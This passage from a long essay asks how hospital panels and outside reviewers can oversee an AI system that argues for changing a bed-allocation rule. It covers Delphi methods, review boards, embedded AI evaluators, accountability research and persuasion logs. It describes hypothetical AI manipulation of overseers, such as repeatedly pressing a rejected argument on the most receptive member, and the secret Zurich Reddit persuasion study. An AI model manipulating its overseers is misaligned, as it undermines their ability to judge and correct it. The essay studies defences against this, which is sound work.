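Speed and Metwally offer a better way to record agreement, because their categories depend on reasons as well as scores. A "strong" consensus requires at least 75% agreement and clearly shared reasons. In a "conditional" consensus, panelists give different scores, but their reasons show that they agree on when a statement applies. For example, one bed panel member might rate the proposal at 30 and another at 70, but both might accept transfers from patients who had consented earlier. Their average rating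 of 50 would not show this possible compromise.

### AI systems as coordinators and panellists

Researchers have started giving both jobs to AI systems. In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), one AI agent collects the answers, rewords them, writes the next questions and decides when the panel has reached consensus. Speed and Metwally note that even a human coordinator's framing affects how members' views reach the rest of the panel. If the bed system coordinated the panel, it could weaken the nurse's objection just by paraphrasing it. A person outside the panel should coordinate instead, passing on members' reasons in their own words and removing only identifying details.

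In *Scalable Delphi* (Tobias Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), AI models served as both panellists and mediator. In one test, they predicted how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, given other agents' results. For the two leading models in the study, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98 (the maximum is 1). AI panellists may therefore help with factual estimates, such as how many transfers the new bed rule would cause.

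But their agreement is weak evidence if they all run on the same model. In another test, about the risk of ransomware attacks, the researchers gave the panellists invented professional backgrounds. In the first round, panellists on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while panellists with the same background on different models differed by 4.8. After one round of feedback, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points, so copies of one model agreed almost completely while most of the difference between models remained. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual experts that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and so may provide far fewer than 50 independent opinions.

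The ransomware test also shows why a panel should read the reasons behind its numbers. The AI panels gave much lower estimates of the ransom that victims pay than human experts did. Their written reasoning showed that most of the AI panellists had included victims who pay nothing in the average, although the question was only about those who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median. Members of the bed panel might likewise disagree because some take "benefit more" to mean a better chance of surviving and others more years of life.

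Speed and Metwally compared the reasons six sleep specialists and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for their ratings of 20 statements about treating insomnia. Gemini agreed with the specialists' majority on 19. The exception was a new class of drugs, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. Gemini cited research and general principles, but unlike the specialists it never gave reasons based on experience or practicality. The study came from Google, and one facilitator classified all the reasons, so others should repeat it before anyone relies on it. If the pattern holds, an AI panellist could remind the bed panel of published arguments, but the panel would still need the nurse's practical experience.

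### One round for the bed panel

The hospitals could combine parts of both procedures in one round:

1. Each member reads a neutral description of the proposal and the relevant hospital records, written by a person. Without talking to anyone, the member rates the proposal from 0 (certainly keep the old rule) to 100 (certainly change it) and gives a reason. A coordinator outside the panel keeps the answers sealed.
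2. The members read the system's memo and, still without talking, rate the proposal again. They explain any change.
3. The coordinator circulates both sets of ratings and reasons without names, together with a sincere opponent's case for the old rule. The members reply to each other in writing.
4. Each member gives a final rating and votes privately.

A conventional three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, but five people at the same group of hospitals could finish this round much sooner. The system shouldn't see any of the answers before the vote, because it could use them to tailor its arguments.

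The ratings below are invented.

| Member | Before the memo | After the memo | Change | After exchanging reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 35 | 60 | +25 | 45 |
| Nurse | 20 | 40 | +20 | 25 |
| Statistician | 45 | 70 | +25 | 40 |
| Former patient | 30 | 60 | +30 | 55 |
| Ethicist | 55 | 75 | +20 | 70 |
| Average | 37 | 61 | +24 | 47 |

Members of a panel can still disagree after an AI has influenced all of them. Before the memo, four of the five members leaned against the change, and the ratings ranged from 20 to 55. Afterwards, four leaned towards it, and the ratings ranged from 40 to 75. The memo had raised every rating by 20 to 30 points but left the disagreements almost unchanged. If the hospitals had collected only the later ratings, the members would have seemed to be thinking for themselves because they still differed.

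Reconsidering alone probably wouldn't produce such a shift. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, people who answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers barely changed them, but those were factual estimates, and moral ratings may be less stable. As a further check, two of the five members could give their second rating before reading the memo. Two people are too few to settle a single case, but their ratings over many proposals would show how much members change without a memo.

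A shared shift shows that the four members who now favour the change aren't four independent sources of support, so the panel should look for what moved them. The memo may still be right, since a sound argument should also move everyone in the same direction. Suppose the nurse writes that the memo never says how often doctors' predictions of death turn out wrong. The doctor and the statistician realise that they had taken those predictions on trust, and they lower their ratings. The ethicist, who supports the change because arriving first shouldn't give anyone a stronger claim, hardly moves. If the members vote in line with their final ratings, the change fails by three votes to two. The panel also knows which records to check before it considers the proposal again.

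The first rating is an imperfect baseline because conversations with the system about other cases may already have influenced it, as Lyu and colleagues' experiment suggests. The hospitals should therefore also ask new members about the most important rules before they start using the system. Writing down a view may also make people more reluctant to abandon it, even when the memo is right. Anonymous ratings should reduce this reluctance, because nobody has to change their mind in front of colleagues.

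Anonymity is hard to maintain among five people, however. If a reason mentions two patients who recovered on the night shift, everyone will know the nurse wrote it. Removing that detail would protect her but also remove the evidence the others most need to check. The coordinator should let her choose whether to leave the detail in or have someone look up the records and show the panel the evidence without saying who raised it.

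## Can outside ethics review catch what overseers miss?

The panel's members all work with the same system, however carefully they exchange their views. The hospitals could therefore require outsiders to approve any change to the bed rule. Medical research has worked this way for half a century. Its institutional review boards can stop researchers who are sure their plans are right.

### How review boards began

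In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. The judgment set out ten principles for research on people, starting with the subject's voluntary consent, but left researchers to decide whether their own work complied. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964, also relied on doctors' consciences at first. A 1975 revision told researchers to send their plans to an independent committee for comment and guidance.

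By then a scandal had pushed the United States further. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, to record the course of untreated syphilis. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but as GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) recounts, nobody offered it to the men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.)

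The Tuskegee study was reviewed in 1969, after an employee complained. The agency running it convened a panel almost entirely of doctors, and all but one member favoured leaving the men untreated. The reviewers repeated the researchers' mistake because they shared their outlook. A second group of intensive-care specialists might accept the bed memo for the same reason.

Congress responded in 1974 with the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking federal health funding for research on people to set up review boards. The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles. Respect for persons means people should choose freely whether to take part; beneficence means the expected benefits should justify the risks; and justice means the burdens and benefits should fall fairly. The commission didn't rank the principles, so a board has to use its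 judgment when they conflict.

### Approval or advice

Under US regulations, an ethics review board has at least five members, including someone from outside the sciences and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study can answer questions about it but can't vote. Research can't start until the board approves it. The board can require changes, refuse approval, or halt a study already running, and the institution's managers can't overrule a refusal.

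Hospital ethics committees advise on patient care, for example when a family and a doctor disagree about switching off a ventilator. The people involved can usually ignore the advice. Texas is an exception, because its law lets doctors withdraw treatment against a family's wishes if a committee agrees.

Advice can still change what happens. In a trial that Schneiderman, Gilmer and colleagues published in 2003, seven American hospitals randomly offered ethics consultations in half of 551 intensive-care cases involving a conflict over values. Death rates were similar in the two groups. But among patients who died in hospital, those assigned a consultation spent about three fewer days there, and 87% of the staff, patients and relatives who took part in consultations found them helpful. The researchers concluded that consultations reduced treatment that did patients no good. Someone who thinks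 those patients should have been treated for longer could see the shorter stays as harm, and the trial could not show which decisions were right.

An advisory committee would help the bed panel if the panel's members were unsure and wanted advice. It would help less if the AI had already convinced them, because they could read the advice and still vote for the change.

### Do review boards protect anyone?

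Most research on review boards is about process, such as how long they take, whether they follow the regulations and whether they agree with each other. There is very little evidence that boards reduce the number of research subjects who come to harm or who take part without understanding the risks.

Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, pointed this out in a medical journal in 2010. CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs* quotes her account of searching two or three decades of research. She found 45 studies of review boards, none of which had tried to measure how effective the boards were. In a systematic review published in 2011, she and Lura Abbott found that boards varied widely in their decisions, their speed and their reading of the regulations, but found no evaluation of whether the boards protected anyone.

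Ethics boards can treat the same study very differently. Green, Lowery and colleagues sought approval for an observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs and reported the results in 2006. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full board review, and one rejected it as too risky. The subjects faced much the same risks everywhere, so some boards must have been too strict or too lax, but the comparison can't show which. It also doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

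GAO found in 2023 that the problem Grady described remained. The two federal agencies that oversee about 2,300 boards had never assessed how well reviews protect people, and they had no validated measure for doing so. They mostly check whether boards follow the rules, and they inspect few boards. One agency averaged 133 inspections a year and the other aimed for three or four routine ones, which together would reach at most about 6% of boards a year. Abdirisak similarly complains in *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* that boards rarely face the scrutiny they apply to researchers.

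In 2009, GAO ran a test with a known right answer. Its investigators invented a medical device and asked three independent boards, which have no tie to the institutions doing the research, to approve a study of it. One board approved it. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often boards approve studies they should reject, and the test didn't measure how often they reject good ones. It did show that a board can meet, read the papers and vote without noticing that a device is made up. The investigators also registered a fictitious review board with the government, and officials explained that they didn't check whether registrations were true.

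According to the same report, the share of research on experimental drugs reviewed by independent boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Some policymakers worry that boards that earn more by reviewing more studies will be less careful. The hospitals could reduce this risk by appointing their reviewers for a fixed term and paying them the same whatever they decide. The hospitals should also give up the option of taking a refused proposal to someone else.

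The record of review boards is a stronger reason to give outside reviewers similar powers than to expect good judgment from them. Requiring approval guarantees that somebody outside the panel can stop a change. But after fifty years of review boards in medical research, nobody has established whether they stop the right studies.

### What the Zurich committee could and couldn't do

University of Zurich researchers consulted an ethics committee before secretly testing AI persuasion on Reddit. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum r/changemyview. They invented characters for the comments and had a second model guess some users' age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the arguments. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and no user had agreed to take part.

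According to the university, a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024 and called this part exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers didn't follow the last two pieces of advice. The university said that the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force and that responsibility lay with the researchers.

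The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after finishing it. When the moderators made it public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

The committee had identified much of what people would object to a year later. It failed because it could not stop the study, or even make the researchers explain why they hadn't taken its advice. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to tailored arguments without consulting the committee again. Under an American-style review board, the researchers would have needed approval for a change like that.

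But a binding vote might not have prevented the study. In a reply that the moderators published, the university called the project's insights important and its risks minimal, and a committee that agreed might have approved it. The researchers also had a moral argument, which did not come from an AI and which they seem to have found convincing. They argued that people with bad intentions could already do this, that the public needed to know how well it worked, and that asking for consent would have ruined the test.

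If the bed panel consults outsiders, the hospitals should decide beforehand whether the outsiders can reject its proposal. The hospitals should also require a new review whenever the panel changes its proposal after approval.

### Outside reviewers inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began letting outsiders examine their work from within. These reviewers assess whether models are dangerous and don't judge the moral arguments that models make. But like the hospitals, they have to examine something that insiders understand better.

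Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with much the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies. The company compares them to the examiners who work inside banks.

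Under earlier, stricter terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's case about dangerous behaviour by its models. Anthropic didn't block the review or remove anything from it. But readers who see only published reviews can't know how many a company has blocked, which is a good reason not to give companies a veto.

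The new terms have already led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

However, readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to state that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this isn't enough while the science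 of these risks is so young. Auditors have no settled methods to apply, so their verdicts rest on personal judgment that others need to see in order to criticise. This applies even more strongly to verdicts on moral arguments.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify it. METR also has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take back. This second objection is harder to answer, because a company can hire reviewers with fewer friends in the industry but can't grant itself an independent regulator. In that respect METR is more like a hospital ethics committee than a review board, because it can embarrass the company but can't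 refuse permission.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. One critic, Sydney Von Arx, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

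Apollo Research has assigned six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but doesn't think it keeps Altman's promise. In December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the limits on access might leave Apollo unable to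 answer either question.

### Whether insiders speak freely

Reviewers depend on insiders to tell them where to look. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". A dispute at OpenAI in October shows how fragile this help can be.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. NPR reports that Korbak was the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating a cyberattack by OpenAI's models. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking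 to METR was part of the job.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, but it can also use secrecy rules to get rid of critics. Colleagues can become more cautious without knowing which happened. The three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

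The hospitals could avoid some of this by writing down in advance what staff may tell the reviewers, and making those permissions broad. A nurse who thinks the panel has ignored a problem should be able to speak to the reviewers without asking a manager or being on an approved list. The reviewers would need to see identifiable patient records under the usual duty of confidentiality, and could leave the identifying details out of their report. If the hospitals removed anything else from the report, the reviewers should be free to say so, as METR did.

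### What should a reviewer of the memo see?

If the bed memo persuaded five experienced people, it may well persuade an outside reviewer who reads it. The hospitals would then treat the reviewer's agreement as an independent judgment, even though the same memo had persuaded everyone. A reviewer who sees only the proposed rule avoids this problem, but may reject a good change because nobody explained the case for it.

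The invented arguments from the discussion of group votes can illustrate the trade-off. Half of the system's unsound arguments are tempting and half are clumsy, and the panel decides by majority. For simplicity, an argument is sound exactly when the change it supports is right. In this example, a committee of five outsiders must also approve each change by majority. If the outsiders read the memo, they judge each kind of argument as accurately as the panel members do. If they see only the proposal and the hospital records, each approves 40% of the wrong changes, however tempting the memo is, and either 70% or 60% of the right ones.

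| What the outside committee sees | Right changes that pass | Wrong changes that pass | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside committee | 94% | 42% | 52 |
| The memo | 89% | 35% | 54 |
| Proposal and records, each member approving 70% of right changes | 79% | 13% | 65 |
| Proposal and records, each member approving 60% of right changes | 64% | 13% | 51 |

Outsiders who read the memo add little, because the arguments that fooled the panel usually fool them too. Those who don't read it stop most of the wrong changes, but whether they improve the overall judgment depends on how much they lose by not hearing the argument. Even a small increase in that loss cancels the gain. They might lose almost nothing on a simple proposal to move beds between wards, but they could lose a good deal on the bed rule, which rests on the case against using time of arrival.

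Outside reviewers can read an argument without being persuaded by it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's written case that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating research, and found that the case didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But those reviewers were specialists assessing a company's claims about its own technology, and a more capable AI arguing about ethics would be a harder test.

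A fair-looking memo may follow weeks in which the system told each panel member something different, or dropped a claim as soon as somebody questioned it. Only a full transcript of the panel's conversations with the system would show this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about models, arguing that testing only the final version couldn't have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. But a transcript would also expose its reader to every argument the system had tried. A summary would expose the reader to less, though much would depend on who wrote it, as with the readers on a divided panel.

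The hospitals could divide the material by the question each reviewer has to answer and release it in stages, instead of picking one of these for everybody.

1. The outside committee first sees the current rule, the proposed rule and the hospital records, with no arguments. Each member writes down a provisional decision, the reasons for it and what else they would need to know.
2. The committee then reads the memo together with the strongest case against it, and decides. Anyone who changes their mind explains why.
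3. A separate reader goes through the full transcript, looking for omissions, pressure and claims that changed from one member to another. This person reports specific passages to the committee before it decides, but has no vote on the rule.

The first stage serves the same purpose as the panel's own ratings before the memo. The second lets a good argument count. In the third, the person with the most exposure to the system stays out of the decision and reports on the system's conduct, which is easier to check than its ethics. If the memo gave the doctor a 5% error rate for predictions of death and gave the statistician 12%, the reader can show both passages to anyone.

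No one has tested this arrangement. It would fail if the reader used the bed system, or a closely related one, to search the transcript, since the AI could then control what the reader noticed. The arrangement also needs one committee for the whole group of hospitals, because Silberman and Kahn (2011) found that review by several local boards was the only kind likely to be burdensome. The committee should have the power to refuse, at least when the panel wants to weaken a protection for patients. It should give written reasons for any refusal and let the panel answer them, since outsiders can be wrong too.

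## Does having to justify and log a decision improve it?

An outside committee can stop a bad change, but only after the panel has approved it. The hospitals could also try to improve the panel's own decision by requiring each member to explain their vote and by logging what the system argued and how the member responded. Members who expect to explain themselves may think harder before they vote, and someone who reads the log later may notice what they missed.

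### When accountability improves thinking

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on what happens when people expect to justify their judgments to others, and found that the effects vary widely. People think more self-critically mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must answer to an audience whose views they don't know and who cares how they reached their decision. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards that view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

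Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these conditions by asking 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty. They promised some participants confidentiality and told the rest to expect a recorded conversation in which they would have to justify their views to another participant. Some of those expecting a conversation knew nothing about the other participant's politics, while others heard that they would face a liberal or a conservative. Some participants wrote down their private thoughts before rating the policies, and others did so afterwards.

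Two people rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue got a 1, and someone who recognised competing considerations got a 3. Higher scores required explaining how the considerations were related.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
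| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to answer to someone whose views they didn't know thought in more complex ways, but only if they hadn't yet taken a position. If they had, accountability made their thinking simpler, regardless of whom they expected to answer to. Taking a position did not simplify thinking by itself, since people who answered to nobody showed about the same complexity whether or not they had taken one.

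When people knew their audience's views, they also shifted towards them. On a seven-point scale from conservative to liberal, the average position was 4.8 in the confidential group, 5.5 among people expecting a liberal and 4.4 among those expecting a conservative. The shift appeared only when people wrote down their thoughts first. The researchers think people had tried to see the issue from the other person's perspective and partly adopted it.

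Even the best group averaged only about 2 out of 7, and complex thinking isn't necessarily correct. But Tetlock and colleagues cite other experiments in which accountability reduced recognised errors, such as overconfidence and giving too much weight to what people heard first. They also cite one in which accountability made an error worse. Decision-makers with little job security who answered to a sceptical board were the most likely to keep putting resources into a failing policy.

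The hospitals should therefore tell the panel members, before they read the memo, that they will have to explain their decision. Whoever hears the explanation shouldn't reveal a view of the bed rule beforehand. A hospital board that has publicly promised to reduce deaths would be a poor choice, because the members could guess which vote it wanted. This pressure can affect professionals too. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting of real advertising staff, in which accountability could lead them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate.

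Members who refuse also shouldn't have to justify their refusal to the system, because they already know its view. A member might shift towards the memo's position while preparing for that conversation.

Members who also had to justify the sealed rating they gave before reading the memo might defend it rather than reconsider it. The hospitals can reduce this risk by asking members to justify only their final vote, and by telling them that changing their rating won't count against them.

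### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability has led people to make better-calibrated probability estimates and to give up failing investments more readily.

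But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know what the evaluators considered good reasoning, so they had to prepare for any objection. Organisations usually tell employees which procedures to follow, and employees can protect themselves by following even inadequate ones. If the hospitals gave panel members a form with a box marked "I considered the objections", the members would probably tick it whether or not they had.

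Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people, who answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned forecasters to be scored on accuracy, on the quality of their reasoning and effort, or on both equally. They then averaged each group's forecasts and calculated Brier scores. In the version they used, a perfect score is 0, and always giving two outcomes equal chances earns 0.5.

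| What the forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 |
| Reasoning and effort | 0.33 |

Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did best, but those held accountable for their reasoning wrote explanations that were more useful to other people. A group that was not held accountable for anything scored 0.41. Comparing that group with the others provides only weak evidence for accountability in general, because the researchers recruited it separately and with fewer entry requirements.

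The hospitals can score the factual predictions behind a moral judgment for accuracy in this way, but not the judgment itself. A member who supports the change because they believe doctors' predictions of death are wrong less than 5% of the time could write that figure down, and the hospitals could compare it with their records six months later. For the moral part, the hospitals can judge only the member's reasoning, but stating it clearly would at least let the other members examine it.

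There is little direct evidence on whether accountability helps people judge an AI's advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), the closest recent experiment, attributes over-reliance on AI partly to badly designed incentives. It found that changing the incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. This suggests that over-reliance depends partly on motivation, which accountability might also change. But a member motivated to find a flaw in the memo may still be unable to find one.

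### What recording does by itself

If accountability depends so much on the audience, simply recording people may not change much. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock ran a randomized trial of police body cameras with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and reported it in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019). The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force, civilian complaints, other police activities and court outcomes.

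Before the Washington trial, the most commonly cited study of police body cameras took place in Rialto, California, in 2012 and suggested that cameras had a calming effect, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*. The two studies may have had different results because the police forces differ, and Yokum and colleagues apply their conclusion particularly to places like Washington. Their trial might also have missed some of the effect if officers without cameras behaved better when a colleague nearby was wearing one.

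The comparison with the bed panel is loose. A police officer may have seconds to decide whether to use force, while the panel has weeks, and being recorded doesn't require anyone to give reasons. The Washington trial is a good reason not to expect that storing the panel's conversations will by itself improve its decisions, but it is weaker evidence about whether writing down reasons before a vote would help.

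### What a persuasion log would contain

To reveal persuasion, a log has to show how a person's view changed as well as what they decided. The table shows what the doctor on the panel might record, using the invented ratings from the Delphi example, where 100 means certainly changing the bed rule.

| Part of the log | The doctor's entry |
|---|---|
| Full exchange with the system | The memo, each question and reply, and the time of each |
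| View before the memo | 35: the old rule protects patients whose doctors give up too early |
| View after the memo | 60: arriving first seems a poor reason to live |
| Objections and answers | Asked whether families would lose trust in the hospital; the system cited a survey |
| Facts checked | None; took the memo's predictions of death on trust |
| Objections still open | How often those predictions turn out wrong (raised by another member) |
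| Final view and vote | 45: against the change until someone checks the predictions |

Software can store the exchange automatically, but the doctor has to write the rest at the time. If the doctor had waited until after the vote, the log might contain a defence of the decision instead of the doctor's actual reasons for it. The ratings matter because people often don't notice that an AI has influenced them, as in the experiment Wright describes.

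The full exchange matters because a summary could leave out the part that persuaded the overseer. A reader of the doctor's log could check whether the survey exists and whether it measured trust in hospitals. The reader could also see that the doctor's objection about families was answered but a more important question never came up.

Panel members should log the arguments they reject as well as those they accept, so that a reader can find any sound arguments they turned down.

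### What a series of logs can show

Gradual persuasion is hard to see in a single log. Suppose that each conversation with the system moves a member's rating of a related moral question by one point on average, but that ratings also vary from one occasion to the next for other reasons, so that individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. A one-point change after a single conversation would then mean nothing. The average change over *n* conversations has a standard error of

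10 ÷ √*n*.

After 400 conversations the standard error is 0.5 points, so an average shift of one point is twice that and probably not due to chance.

Few overseers would put up with rating a moral question before and after each of 400 conversations. The hospitals could instead ask every member to judge a short set of cases every three months, varying the details so that members don't just repeat remembered answers. People who don't use the system should judge the same cases. If both groups' judgments shift in the same direction, the cause may be a new medical study or a change in public opinion. If only the users' judgments shift, someone should read their logs to find out which arguments recur.

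Such a shift might be an improvement. Members who deal with hundreds of difficult cases may learn something from the system that others haven't.

A series can also show whether the system raises a subject with one person more often than with others. Suppose the five members use the system equally and it raises the bed rule in 40 conversations. Each member would hear about it eight times on average. If the subject came up at random, the chance of any member hearing about it 20 times or more would be only about 1 in 10,000. An uneven count could still have an innocent explanation, such as one member often asking about transfers. But if the system keeps bringing a rejected argument, in new words, to the member who came closest to accepting it, the hospitals should investigate, even if each conversation looks harmless.

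### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It doesn't require a record of what overseers believed before and after a system argued with them. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must show when each use began and ended and who verified the result, among other details.

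The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that human overseers be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system's provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a machine's output. But knowing about this tendency may not help someone recognise a particular bad argument, and the legal power to override a system is of little use to a panel that the system has convinced.

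The European Commission's *Article 26* text also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If a hospital kept them only that long and a new bed rule also expired after six months, then by the time the panel reviewed the rule, the hospital might have deleted the record of how the system had argued for it.

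None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A bed system might belong to the first group if it performs emergency triage, or to the second if it counts as a medical device.

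Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The hospitals therefore shouldn't wait for the law before starting a persuasion log, and complying with the law wouldn't give them one.

### How justifying and logging can backfire

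Having to give reasons may favour the side whose reasons are better written. A member who accepts the memo can copy its arguments into the log. A member who thinks the conclusion is wrong but can't say why may vote for the change because that vote is easier to defend. The hospitals should therefore let members write "I can't answer this argument, but I'm not yet ready to act on it." This would sometimes protect a prejudice, so the member should also say what evidence or further argument would change their mind. Members should write their reasons without an AI's help, since otherwise the log might contain the AI's reasoning under a person's name.

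Some members may respond to a log by saying less. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, people who expected to justify their views rated their nervousness at 4.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't. A nurse may not want to write that a senior doctor's predictions are unreliable, and members may have their frankest conversations off the record. To limit this, the log could include every exchange between members and the system, but only the reasons members choose to record from their private discussions. The hospitals could also promise not to use the log in performance reviews.

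The wording of a request for justification may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to help others understand their views with telling them to defend those views, but note that researchers still have to work out the effects of such differences. Too much protection would also be a problem, because members who never face a difficult question about their reasons aren't accountable.

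It's possible that nobody will read the logs. The panel might have 300 conversations with the system in a month, too many for one person to study carefully. If the system made the same misleading claim in six of them, a reader who picked 30 at random would have about a 47% chance of seeing it at all. The hospitals could have someone read every log on a proposal to weaken a protection for patients, plus a random sample of the rest. An AI from another company could help find repeated claims, but a person should also read some logs that it didn't select. Members are also more likely to take their entries seriously if the reader sometimes asks about them.

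The most serious danger is that a developer could use the logs to make a system more persuasive. A log that pairs each argument with the change in a member's rating is almost ideal training data because it records which arguments worked, on whom and by how much. A developer who meant no harm could produce the same effect by training a model to give replies that overseers find helpful or convincing, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

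The hospitals should keep the ratings and private reasons where neither the system nor its developer can read them, and their contract should forbid training on the logs. If the developer needs evidence to fix a fault, the hospitals can send the relevant passages without the ratings. They should also avoid repeatedly choosing the new version of the system whose proposals the panel accepts most often, because that would select for persuasiveness even without any training.

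## What do the safeguards cost when the AI is right?

Critics, waiting periods and outside committees either delay a change to the bed rule or make it harder to pass. These safeguards protect patients if the memo is wrong. If it is right, they help keep a mistaken rule in place, and people with good chances of survival will keep dying while the panel waits, consults and votes again. A veto could prolong this for years.

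### Are we probably making a serious moral mistake?

Large moral errors may be common even among people who mean well. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe now without knowing it. A moral catastrophe is a serious wrong that affects very many people and implicates much of society.

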